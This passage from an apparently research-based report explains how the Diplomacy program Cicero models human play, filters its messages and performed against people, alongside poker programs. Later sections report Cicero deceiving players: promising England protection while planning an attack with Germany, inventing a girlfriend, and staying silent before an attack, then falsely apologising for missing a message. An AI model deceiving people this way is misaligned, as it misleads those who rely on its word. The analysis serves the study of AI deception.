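The ranks come from a rating that also accounts for the strength of the opposition and the country each player drew. The human in second place averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points. The researchers accept that, with errors this large, the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is easier to trust, because its standard error is about 5 points and its direction matches what the researchers expected from earlier experiments.

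Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program was which, and all three found DORA poor. One noted that it seemed to play as if opponents would always make their best move, with no allowance for vindictiveness, so Russian attacks repeatedly caught it out when it played Turkey. People evidently hold grudges within a single anonymous game, and a program that has only played itself has not encountered them.

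The experts all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, so their judgements are imprecise. The expert who called it exceptional still criticized it for seeming to reassess its alliances every turn and sometimes dropping one before it could benefit from the work it had put in. Diplodocus looks only one turn ahead before it estimates the outcome, and Cicero does the same.

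### Predicting what people will do

Cicero needs a model of human play that takes the conversation into account. Its developers had records of 125,261 online games. Of these, 40,408 included messages, almost 13 million in total. The developers trained a language model on these records to predict every player's orders from the board, the recent moves and the messages visible to one player. They call its prediction the *anchor policy*.

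If Cicero relied on imitation alone, other players could manipulate it by thanking it for agreeing to moves it had never agreed to. In one position from the supplement to the Cicero paper, the imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would carry an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had made no such agreement, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that in human games, people usually send such a message only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat it as a sign that the move was coming.

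Cicero therefore combines the anchor policy with an estimate of what each move is worth to the player who makes it. The method is called *piKL* (the "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another). It assumes that player *i* chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the player's expected score when the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ. The anchor policy is τᵢ, and *D* is the divergence between the two policies:

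*D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(*a*) · ln[πᵢ(*a*) / τᵢ(*a*)], summed over the actions *a*

*D* is zero if the player does exactly what the imitation model predicts, and it grows as the player deviates from that prediction. λ, called the *anchor strength*, sets the size of the penalty for deviating. When λ is very large, piKL predicts the same actions as the imitation model, and when λ is close to zero, it predicts that players will do whatever scores best.

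If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy has a simple form. Each action's probability is proportional to

τᵢ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from action *a*. So λ is the gain in expected score that multiplies the odds of an action by *e*, or about 2.7.

### A worked example

Suppose Cicero is playing France, and England has a fleet in the English Channel that can either withdraw or attack. The numbers in this example are invented. England can expect 16% of the points at the end of the game if it withdraws and 20% if it attacks. Before any talk, the imitation model predicts a 60% chance of an attack. Then England promises to withdraw, and since people often do what they say, the predicted chance of an attack falls to 20%.

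With λ = 0.1, the four extra points multiply the odds of an attack by exp(0.04/0.1), or about 1.49. After the promise, the imitation model's odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 1.49 gives 0.37, a probability of 27%. This is the best compromise under the formula for *U*. If England followed the imitation model exactly, its expected score would be 0.168, with no penalty. If it always attacked, its expected score would be 0.200, with a penalty of 0.161. Attacking 27% of the time gives an expected score of about 0.171 and a penalty of just over 0.001, so *U* is slightly more than 0.169.

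| Anchor strength λ | Chance of attack before the promise | Chance of attack after the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 27% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 93% |

In the top row, the promise changes the prediction a great deal, because the prediction relies on what people usually do after such messages. It has little effect in the bottom row, because England would gain too much by breaking it. Cicero doubts a promise to the extent that the player would profit from breaking it, and has no separate mechanism for detecting lies during play.

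Cicero draws λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. This treats the opponent as one of several possible types of player, since nobody knows how closely a particular opponent will stick to the usual human pattern. Cicero also raises these values when the outcome is especially uncertain, and multiplies them by ten on the first turn, when human openings vary a lot.

### Choosing a move

England's and France's best moves depend on each other, so Cicero has to work out both policies together. It does this separately for each of the other six players because conversations are private. If Cicero is playing Italy and has arranged an attack with Austria, it can't assume that France knows about the attack when it predicts France's moves.

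A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders, far too many to compare, so Cicero keeps about 35 plausible ones for each player. It then simulates 256 rounds with each opponent. In each round, both players adjust their policies to what the other has been doing, while a faster model fills in the orders of the remaining five. Cicero then samples 1,000 combinations of everyone else's moves and gives more weight to those in which the moves fit together, since the others may have made deals that Cicero can't see.

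It then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · ln τ(*a*)

The second term slightly favours the move that a human in Cicero's position would be likely to make after the same conversation. Suppose that, given what Cicero has said, the imitation model gives a 90% probability to the move it agreed to and 10% to a betrayal. The second term then favours the agreed move by 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.0066, so Cicero will break the agreement if that raises its expected share of the final points by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The conversation affects Cicero's predictions of other players much more than it restricts Cicero's own moves.

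The Cicero paper illustrates the whole calculation with an example in which Cicero, playing France, was fighting England and proposed that they stop. Bakhtin and colleagues tested three English replies. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an English retreat with 85% probability, pulled back its own fleet and moved its armies away from the coast. When England answered that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and prepared for one. In the third reply, England agreed on condition that Cicero also give up Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place, because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

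### Where the rest of the game comes in

piKL treats each turn as a separate small game whose payoff is an estimate of how the whole game will end. Maximising the supply centres gained on that turn instead would be a terrible way to play Diplomacy. To estimate the payoff, Cicero simulates the orders for the current turn and uses its value function to estimate what the resulting position is worth.

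The value function estimates outcomes only up to the end of the current game, which in the league meant the end of 1908. Its inputs include the board, the recent moves, the year, the season and the scoring system, but no messages. Because the year is an input, the function can assign the same position different values in 1902 and 1908.

Bakhtin and colleagues could have trained the value function on human games alone, but they had only about 100,000 final results, and a single result reveals little about who was ahead five years earlier. They used self-play instead, with a penalty for straying from human-like play. After each simulated turn, training pulls the value *V*(*s*) of a position *s* towards the average value of the positions that could follow it:

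*V*(*s*) ≈ Σ σ(*a*) · *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))

Here σ(*a*) is the probability that the players make the joint move *a*, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the resulting position. Over many games, training uses the real scores at the end of each game to estimate the values of positions just before the end, and then of earlier ones. In simulated games against six agents that imitated humans, Cicero scored 32.0%, compared with 25.8% when its value function was learned only from human games.

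The value function can lead Cicero to pass up an immediate gain. For example, Cicero might be Italy in 1904, with six centres and a chance to take a seventh from its ally Austria. If taking it would leave Italy open to Turkey, the value function might estimate Italy's final share at 22% without the capture and 19% with it, and Cicero would leave Austria alone. If the same chance came on the last turn of 1908, Italy might have six centres, Austria five, and the others eight, six, five, four and none. Under the league's scoring, Italy's share would be 36/202, or 18%, without the capture and 49/206, or 24%, with it. Nothing that happens afterwards can lower Cicero's score, so it should take the centre.

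Cicero's value function estimates what a position is worth for the rest of the game, much as a continuation value would have to estimate what the end of one game is worth for later ones. But it uses only what is visible on the board. Suppose Cicero reaches the same position by the same recent moves in two games, but has lied to Austria for three years in one of them. The value function gives both positions the same value. The messages do affect Cicero's prediction of what Austria will do this turn, because the imitation model takes them as input, but they don't affect its estimate of what a resentful Austria will do in 1906.

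### Turning moves into messages

Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained first on internet text and then on Diplomacy conversations. Without further guidance, it writes like an average player and may propose illegal or pointless moves. So Cicero gives the model an *intent*, a list of planned orders for Cicero and the message's recipient. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with Turkish support, the model might generate a message requesting that support from Turkey.

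To train the model, the developers needed an intent for every message in the human games. They trained another model to infer the orders that a message implied, because people lie and change their minds, so the orders they later gave might not match what they had written. They first removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely the other player was to complain afterwards of having been lied to. After each message, they also added a made-up exchange in which both sides confirmed their orders. On 194 hand-labelled examples, the inferred orders matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

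During play, Cicero's half of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. For the recipient's half, Cicero considers moves that the recipient is reasonably likely to make and that a human might plausibly suggest, and picks the one that is best for Cicero. This choice gives no weight to the recipient's welfare, but many of Cicero's proposals are good for both sides because piKL gives high probability to moves that benefit the player who makes them.

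The intent also covers the next turn, but Cicero fills in that part with a model that imitates humans instead of planning it, partly to save time and partly because the future position is so uncertain. When Cicero discusses what an ally might do next year, it is therefore mostly producing the sort of thing people say at that point in a game. It makes no internal commitment to follow through, and it may choose a different plan when it recalculates next year. The plan can change even within a turn, since Cicero recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message.

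Two experts from the research team rated messages written for 126 positions, without knowing which model had written each one. They judged 93% of the messages written with intents to be consistent with Cicero's plan, and 37% to be of notably high quality. For a model that saw the board but had no intent, the figures were 83% and 29%.

### Filtering the messages

Even with an intent, the language model made many mistakes, so Cicero filtered its drafts. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense, such as a wrong place name or a contradiction. The developers had trained them to tell real messages from deliberately corrupted ones, and in live games the classifiers together rejected 53% of drafts. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move look less likely. It caught about 65% of the contradictions in a test set, but also rejected about 24% of the other messages.

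Another filter removes messages that would hurt Cicero strategically. For example, if Cicero is about to attack Germany, honestly telling Germany its plans would be a blunder. For each of eight draft messages, Cicero uses piKL to predict how the recipient would move after receiving it, then calculates the expected final score of its own planned move against that response. If the scores of the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the bottom three drafts and picks at random from the rest. The developers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When experts had a preference between a message the filter kept and one it rejected, they chose the kept one 62% of the time, slightly better than chance.

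This filter gives a message credit only for changing what the recipient does this turn. A kind word that makes Austria more loyal two years later is worth nothing in the calculation unless it also changes Austria's next orders. (Cicero does send friendly messages, since people send them and the language model imitates people.)

Talking helped Cicero coordinate with other players, though less closely than humans did. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the supported move took place. This happened 2.6 times per game. It would have happened 2.1 times if Cicero had kept the orders it planned at the start of each turn, before anyone spoke, and 1.6 times if Diplodocus, which ignores messages, had played in the same positions. Human players averaged 3.5.

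### The league results

Cicero played 40 games in an online "blitz" league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took up to two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in all. Its 82 human opponents didn't know that one of the players was a program.

Cicero scored 25.8% on average, where an outright winner gets 100% and an equal share is 14.3%. A player with seven centres, for example, gets 26% if the others have seven, six, five, four, three and two. The shares in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's six opponents had to average 12.4%. The paper also reports this figure, which is less than half of Cicero's score, but it isn't separate evidence.

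Cicero's rank depends on which players are counted. By average score, it came tenth of all 83 players, but six of the nine above it had played only one game with it, and a single lucky game can produce a very high average. Among the 46 players with more than one game, Cicero came fourth, the basis for the claim that it ranked in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played five or more, it came second, behind a player who averaged 35% over 11 games. The third-place player averaged 24.5% over six games, so close to Cicero that their order could easily be luck. Within the league, Cicero also won an eight-game tournament that had 21 participants and ranked them by their best three games.

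Bakhtin and colleagues give no standard error for Cicero's average. If its scores varied from game to game about as much as Diplodocus's did, the standard error over 40 games would be roughly 4.5 points, which would put Cicero about two and a half standard errors above an equal share. This is good evidence that Cicero was better than the average player in this league, but no evidence that it was better than the best players.

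The short turns probably helped Cicero. It sometimes contradicted itself, and its developers suspect that players overlooked this partly because they were in a hurry and partly because humans make similar mistakes. With a day to negotiate each turn, as in some online games, players would have had time to notice.

### Hidden names and missing relationships

The league hid usernames during play, so it couldn't test whether a reputation from earlier games matters. The researchers had reason to hide the program's identity, since several players in earlier no-talk experiments said they had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. But the paper on Diplodocus, which also played anonymously, acknowledges that an important part of Diplomacy is knowing people's styles and using that knowledge to decide whom to trust. In a club where the same seven people meet every month, Cicero might do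 much worse because it doesn't consider future games. The league removed most of the advantage that a human with longer-term aims could have had, so we can learn little from Cicero's score about the size of that advantage.

Another limit is that Cicero planned its dialogue only around the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues state that it didn't model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game, and they think modeling this might let it use dialogue more strategically. A program could do so and still be a one-episode agent. It might spend 1902 winning Austria's confidence because it expected to need Austria in 1906, without caring what Austria's player thought of it after the game. Cicero's results therefore probably understate how well an agent can negotiate when it cares only about the current game.

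## Did Cicero win through trust, tactics or deception?

The evidence suggests that Cicero won mostly through tactics, though that evidence is weaker than some published claims imply. How it won matters because if persistent goals help anywhere in Diplomacy, they should help with trust, since a player who cares about later games has more reason to keep promises. If Cicero won because people trusted it, an agent can earn useful trust without caring about anything after the game. If it won by moving its armies and fleets better than they did, we can learn little about trust from its league score. And if it won by deceiving people, it might have done much worse against players who recognised it from an earlier game.

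### Why honesty can pay within one game

Players in Diplomacy soon discover a lie about moves, because everyone sees all the orders at the end of the turn. In the account that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, Zijlstra explains that lies must be rare to work, since each one makes the other player less likely to believe the next message. A league game has sixteen rounds of negotiation with the same six people, so a player caught lying in game year 1902 still has to negotiate with them until 1908.

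Suppose Italy's alliance with Austria adds one percentage point to Italy's final share for every turn it lasts. This turn, Italy has a one-time chance to gain four points by attacking Austria and ending the alliance. If ten turns remain, the alliance is worth ten points and Italy should keep its word, but if only three remain, Italy should attack. A player who cares only about this game can therefore be honest for most of it.

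Honesty also helps within a single turn, because Austria can't support Italy's move if Italy has told it the wrong one.

Cicero never calculated whether honesty would pay off later in the game, because its value function ignores messages. Its honesty came from its designers, who made it write each message to fit the move it currently planned. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this to make Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as possible, though it risked revealing its plans to an enemy. They describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also found that the top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so they had Cicero try to contact every other player at the start of each turn in the first two years of the game. If Cicero won people's trust, it did so by following these rules, which suit a long game.

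Players can also earn trust without words. Zijlstra describes how Diplodocus, playing Germany in the version without talk, built mainly fleets early on, although Germany is traditionally an army power. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so France could attack its weak western border. Most French players didn't, because they could see the fleets and thought they were no threat, so they didn't need to know Germany's reputation. Zijlstra sees the opening as a strong pitch for an alliance. He suspects that experienced players, including himself, could raise their average scores by copying it, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game that might have gone well.

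### How much did talking help?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its results. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four could not. The three used ordinary language in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about specific moves got through, and in the last 60, they sent random messages from old human games.

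Copies of Cicero that sent real messages did not finish with clearly more supply centres than copies that sent random ones, as they should have if conversation mattered a lot. The best form of communication, messages about moves only, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6). Messages could still have a useful effect, since players average fewer than five centres and a gain of 0.9 would be almost a fifth of that. The games also had no human players, and Cicero's designers built its dialogue to win the cooperation of humans.

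The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four humans in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. They recruited the humans from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Turns lasted ten minutes, and the players knew they were playing with a program. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Wongkamjan and colleagues say this strongly suggests that its strategy is superhuman.

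Cicero was very probably stronger on average than the players recruited online for these 24 games, but the games can't show that it was better than the best humans. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had had an equal chance, they would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more about 1% of the time. Cicero also played mostly among copies of itself, so it probably predicted other players' moves more accurately than in the league.

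Cicero's advantage over humans varied a lot by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and humans with 1.0, but as Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and humans 3.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that humans compete well with Cicero as countries whose units need careful coordination. This is a guess based on few games, since humans played England, for example, only five times.

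A better test would be to let Cicero play humans with messages about moves only, and see whether it still wins as often. Wongkamjan and colleagues were planning five to ten such games in 2024.

### What successful players talk about

Among humans, talking and doing well go together. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had a language model label the messages in 4,000 human games for eight tactics. On a sample of 128 messages, its labels agreed moderately well with those of three experts. The researchers then compared what each player wrote in a year with the number of centres the player gained or lost that year. All eight tactics went with gaining centres, but players who write more use more of every tactic, so the researchers also ran a regression that allowed for the volume of messages. Five of the tactics show the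 difference:

| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained | Regression coefficient, allowing for volume |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Passing on information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reassuring the other player | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Expressing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The signs of the coefficients are more informative than their sizes, because the regression also lets each effect vary with message length. Even the strongest correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained. The causation may also run the other way, since a player whose attack is going well has more moves to discuss and more people wanting to discuss them. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres at the time. The winners still used more of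 the tactics, most clearly when they held five or six centres.

Cicero's messages fit the first row of the table because it based them on planned orders. In the 24 games with humans, each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages, and each human sent about 107.

Li and colleagues also asked three language models to write the next message in 1,000 negotiations taken from human games. All three expressed personal thoughts and offered reassurance less than humans did, but the regression gives little reason to think that more of either would help. Training on messages from players who were gaining centres made the models' style more human. The models never played full games, so nobody knows whether this would have helped them win. They were also small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and larger models may negotiate quite differently.

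### Persuasion and broken promises

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had the humans enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and took Cicero's plans from its logs. If England suggested a move that Germany hadn't planned and Germany then made it, they counted that as persuasion. If Germany said it would make a move and didn't, they counted that as a broken promise. A program found the suggestions and promises by translating the messages into a formal notation.

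| Sender and recipient | Successful attempts at persuasion | Messages with a broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Humans and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but humans succeeded with other humans about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the league, where nobody knew that a program was playing. In this study people knew, and they got better at identifying it as the game went on, especially if they had played against it before. The measure also doesn't count proposals for moves that the other player already meant to make, and Cicero chooses its proposals from moves it considers likely. But in a survey with 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the programs, while 31%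 disagreed that they had been able to do so with other players.

Per message, Cicero seems to have broken its promises to humans about half as often as humans broke theirs to each other. But Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages, so per game each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 promises and each human about 1.4. These counts are rough, because a program flagged the broken promises, and when experts checked a sample, about half were false alarms. The program also couldn't detect lies about friendships and alliances, which people often tell. So the study gives no sign that Cicero was more deceptive than the humans, and only weak evidence that it was more honest.

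The humans had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and only 7.1% of those from other humans. But they were very bad at detecting lies. Humans admitted to 45 lies in their messages to one another, and the recipients spotted five of them. The recipients also suspected 157 messages that the senders hadn't marked as lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a follow-up by seven of the same researchers, presents a detector that uses a value function to check proposals for signs of deception. It is usually right when it flags a lie, but it misses many, and it too works only on messages about specific moves.

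Humans in the study also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. If that is right, players lie more to an agent they expect to forgive or forget. Or people may just feel less bad about lying to a machine.

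### The charge of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, accuse Cicero of premeditated deception, broken agreements and outright lies. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals, and they count Pluribus's bluffs as an example.

Park and colleagues' main case comes from the transcript of a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. They argue that Cicero can't merely have changed its mind, because it had already made the plan with Germany when it offered England protection. Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories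 as the runner-up.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. Cicero's language model was probably producing the kind of excuse that people give after an attack, since it worked from lists of planned orders, which contain no reasons.

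Cicero told its oddest lie after its servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend, which had nothing to do with strategy. The model learned from games in which people chat about their personal lives, so it made up details about its own. Bakhtin and colleagues knew about the problem and blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce it, including "timezone" and "previous game", but they couldn't catch everything.

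Bakhtin and colleagues published their account before this criticism, so they don't answer it directly, but the account shows that they meant honesty in a narrow sense. A message should match the orders that Cicero plans for the current turn when it sends the message, but Cicero can change those orders afterwards. This requirement also doesn't cover a promise to defend England if someone invades, because a list of orders can't express a condition. The language model may simply have written what an ally would usually say.

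By Park and colleagues' definition, Cicero did deceive people. We would call a human who treated England like that deceitful, and the false belief helped Cicero win. Park and colleagues also quote Mike Lewis, one of its developers, as claiming that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, which would have badly misled England about what to expect. But the transcript can't show that the deception was "premeditated". Cicero didn't plan its dialogue beyond the current turn, so it couldn't work out a deception over several turns and then carry it out. Park and colleagues picked out particular messages, so their examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often.

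### Silence, then an apology

Zijlstra describes a subtler way Cicero misled people. When it was about to do something another player wouldn't like, it often didn't write to them. At the start of the next turn, it would apologise for not seeing their message in time and say it would otherwise have changed its orders. According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't do it several times with the same player. People often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, which left Cicero much better off than if it had done what they wanted.

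Suppose Cicero is France and intends to take Belgium from its ally England, and England asks whether Belgium is safe. If Cicero reveals the plan, England will defend Belgium, and Cicero's expected share of the points might fall from 20% to 17%. The value filter tends to remove drafts that reveal the plan, and the filter that compares messages with planned orders tends to remove drafts that deny it. If no draft survives, Cicero stays silent and takes Belgium, although no part of it planned this sequence.

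On the next turn, the conversation contains an unanswered question from an unhappy ally. Human players in this position often say they didn't see the message, so the language model writes the same. The filters are unlikely to block it, because an excuse about last turn doesn't contradict this turn's orders and may make England friendlier.

Zijlstra says that Cicero went silent because the value filter rejected every draft. But according to the supplement to the Cicero paper, that filter removed at most three drafts out of eight, so it could not have silenced Cicero on its own. The other filters probably contributed, and the model that controlled when Cicero sent messages may have too. It had learned from human games whether people write to someone and how long they wait first, and people who are about to attack an ally may well go quiet.

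Zijlstra helped to develop Cicero and gives no counts, so his account is good evidence that this happened but doesn't show how much it added to Cicero's score. In a league with visible names, the trick might also have worked less well a second time, because a player who remembered the excuse could have started the next game suspicious.

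## What does an agent gain by remembering its opponents?

An agent that remembers its opponents can win more from those who make mistakes, even if it cares only about the current episode. How much more depends heavily on whether an opponent keeps making the same mistake after someone starts exploiting it.

### Gain and risk in Rock-Paper-Scissors

Suppose Bob plays Rock half the time, and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Ann's choices are worth on average:

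- Rock: ½·0 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·(+1) = 0
- Paper: ½·(+1) + ¼·0 + ¼·(−1) = 0.25
- Scissors: ½·(−1) + ¼·(+1) + ¼·0 = −0.25

If Ann plays the equilibrium strategy, choosing each move a third of the time, she averages 0 points per round and gains nothing from Bob's preference for Rock. If she always plays Paper, she averages 0.25 points per round, or 25 points over 100 rounds.

Ann first has to discover that Bob plays Rock half the time. In 20 rounds he will play it about ten times, but a player with no habit would do so at least ten times in about 9% of such sessions. In 100 rounds, a player with no habit would very rarely play Rock 50 times or more. At 20 rounds a night, Ann can be fairly sure of Bob's habit after five nights if she remembers them all, but if she forgets everything by morning, she never has enough rounds to rule out luck. Habits are harder to detect in poker, which has vastly more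 situations and often leaves players' cards hidden from each other. Brown and Sandholm note in the Pluribus paper that existing techniques for exploiting opponents need too many observations to match humans except in small games, and Pluribus kept to a fixed strategy.

Exploitation is also risky. If Bob notices that Ann always plays Paper, he can switch to Scissors, and she then loses a point every round. Each loss cancels her average gain from four good rounds. Bob could even set a trap by playing too much Rock until Ann switches to Paper, then switching to Scissors. The extra Rock loses him nothing on average while Ann plays the equilibrium strategy. Ann can reduce the risk by playing the equilibrium mix in nine-tenths of the rounds and Paper in the rest, but this also reduces her gain to a tenth.

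### When a player can exploit mistakes safely

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found that a player in a two-player zero-sum game can safely exploit an opponent only if the player risks no more than the opponent has already given away. Exploitation is safe if the player's average result can't fall below the *value* of the game, which is the average that equilibrium play guarantees (zero in Rock-Paper-Scissors). The opponent gives something away, or makes a *gift*, by choosing an action that does worse than necessary even against equilibrium play.

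Against Ann's even mix, Bob's extra Rocks score zero on average, like everything else he could play, so they aren't gifts. Ann therefore never has anything to risk, and the equilibrium strategy is her only safe one. Suppose Bob can also choose Pass, which loses to all three of her options. Each time he passes, Ann gets one point more than the equilibrium strategy guaranteed her, and she can stake that point later, for example by playing Paper for certain in one round. If Bob answers with Scissors, she loses the extra point and is back to the guaranteed amount, the value of the game.

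Ann can't stake points she won by luck. If she happens to pick Rock when Bob picks Scissors, she wins a point, but her mix would have earned zero on average against Scissors. Her lucky wins only balance her unlucky losses, so they leave nothing to cover a bad bet.

The earlier poker example, in which Ann can bet $100 into a pot of $100, contains both kinds of mistake. Suppose Ann never bluffs. If Bob keeps calling half her bets, as he does at equilibrium, he gains nothing, because her bluffs would have earned her zero on average. To profit, he has to fold every time, which saves him $25 a hand, but if Ann then starts betting all her hands, he loses $25 a hand more than he would have at equilibrium. So her failure to bluff isn't a gift. Checking a hand that is certain to win is a gift, because she gives up the $50 that a bet would have earned on average. Once Bob sees her cards at the showdown,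 he can afford to fold every time for two hands, since the $50 covers the $25 a hand he risks.

In a real game Bob often would not see Ann's cards, so to stay safe he could count only plays that were mistakes whatever she held. The result also applies only to two players, because at a table of six, equilibrium play does not guarantee any value to protect.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, changed between sessions in response to what its opponents did. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it before Pluribus, matched it against four professional two-player specialists: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017. Libratus won by 147 mbb/hand (*p* = 0.0002) and beat each of the four individually.

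The professionals had good reason to study Libratus. Each of the four was guaranteed $20,000 from a $200,000 prize pool, and the organisers divided the other $120,000 according to how much better each player did than the worst of them. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls that the team gave the players a log every evening of all the hands Libratus had held that day. Normally, he says, a player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals could therefore check which cards Libratus had bluffed with and how often, but they still lost by a wide margin.

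The method in Brown and Sandholm's paper on Libratus uses no neural network, although Dharna and colleagues call Libratus a neural-network-based agent. Like Pluribus, Libratus first computed a blueprint by regret minimisation. From the third betting round at the latest, it worked out a more detailed policy for the rest of the hand. A policy worked out for one part of a hand can be easy to exploit, because the opponent may not behave as the calculation assumes. Libratus mostly avoided this by letting the simulated opponent choose, for each pair of cards they might hold, between playing on against the new policy and taking what those cards were worth against the blueprint. If the new policy bluffed too much, the opponent would do better by playing on, and the calculation would correct the policy.

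In the first two rounds, Libratus usually played from the blueprint and rounded an unfamiliar bet to a similar one it knew. An opponent can exploit this rounding. Suppose the pot is $100 and Bob has prepared only for bets of $100 and $200. By the formula for Ann and Bob's game, he should fold 50% of the time to a $100 bet, 67% to a $200 bet and 60% to a $150 bet. If he treats $150 as $100, he calls too often, and Ann's winning hands earn an extra $75 on average instead of $60. If he treats it as $200, he folds too often, and her bluffs make about $17 each on average instead of nothing.

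Every day Libratus recorded which bet sizes its opponents used most in the first round. It picked several, taking into account how common they were and how far they were from the nearest size already in its blueprint, and computed responses overnight. The responses that had come close enough to a stable answer by morning were added to the blueprint for the next day's play. Libratus was therefore more likely to close the gaps that the professionals targeted most often.

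Libratus used what it remembered mainly to correct its own mistakes. Brown and Sandholm write that, to a first approximation, it didn't exploit its opponents, because doing so would have made it exploitable too. The corrections worked against any opponent, including people who had never played Libratus. One small exception was that some overnight calculations assumed the opponent would always use a new bet size, and Libratus applied those results only against players who used that size most of the time.

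In the later rounds, Libratus also shifted all its bet sizes up or down by a random amount of up to 8% that changed from hand to hand, so that the professionals had to keep adjusting. This would have had little use against players who forgot each hand as it ended. Brown and Sandholm were evidently thinking about later hands when they added it, but the program's own calculations covered only the current hand. It never gave up chips in one hand to learn something or mislead an opponent in the next. Libratus therefore had memory across episodes without a persistent goal.

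It is unclear how much the memory helped. Brown and Sandholm tested the search by playing Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The raw blueprint lost by 8 mbb/hand (95% interval −23 to 7), while Libratus with the full search won by 63 mbb/hand (35 to 91). They reported no such comparison for the overnight repairs. Libratus might have beaten the professionals without the repairs, but we can't tell from the match because they ran throughout it.

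### Total winnings or elimination

Whether exploitation beats equilibrium play depends on the other players and on how results are scored. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs both by total winnings and by elimination. For the elimination ranking, the organisers removed the program with the lowest winnings, recalculated the winnings among the rest, and repeated this until one program was left.

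The two rankings can have different winners. In this invented example, Steady plays close to equilibrium, Hunter looks for mistakes to exploit, and Novice makes many of them. The figures are winnings in mbb/hand.

| | Against Steady | Against Hunter | Against Novice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Hunter | −20 | | 300 | 280 |
| Novice | −50 | −300 | | −350 |

Hunter ranks first by total winnings because it takes so much from Novice. In the elimination ranking, Novice goes out first, and Steady then beats Hunter.

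When programs are ranked by total winnings, the margins between the strong ones can be small enough that results against a weak entrant decide who finishes first. Baby Tartanian8 beat the next two strongest programs by only 12 and 24 mbb/hand. A rival could lose to it by that much and still finish with more money if it won 100 mbb/hand more than Baby Tartanian8 did from a weak entrant. Professional poker is closer to this kind of ranking, since professionals want weak opponents at the table and gain nothing by eliminating them. Remembering those opponents' mistakes is probably worth a lot to a professional.

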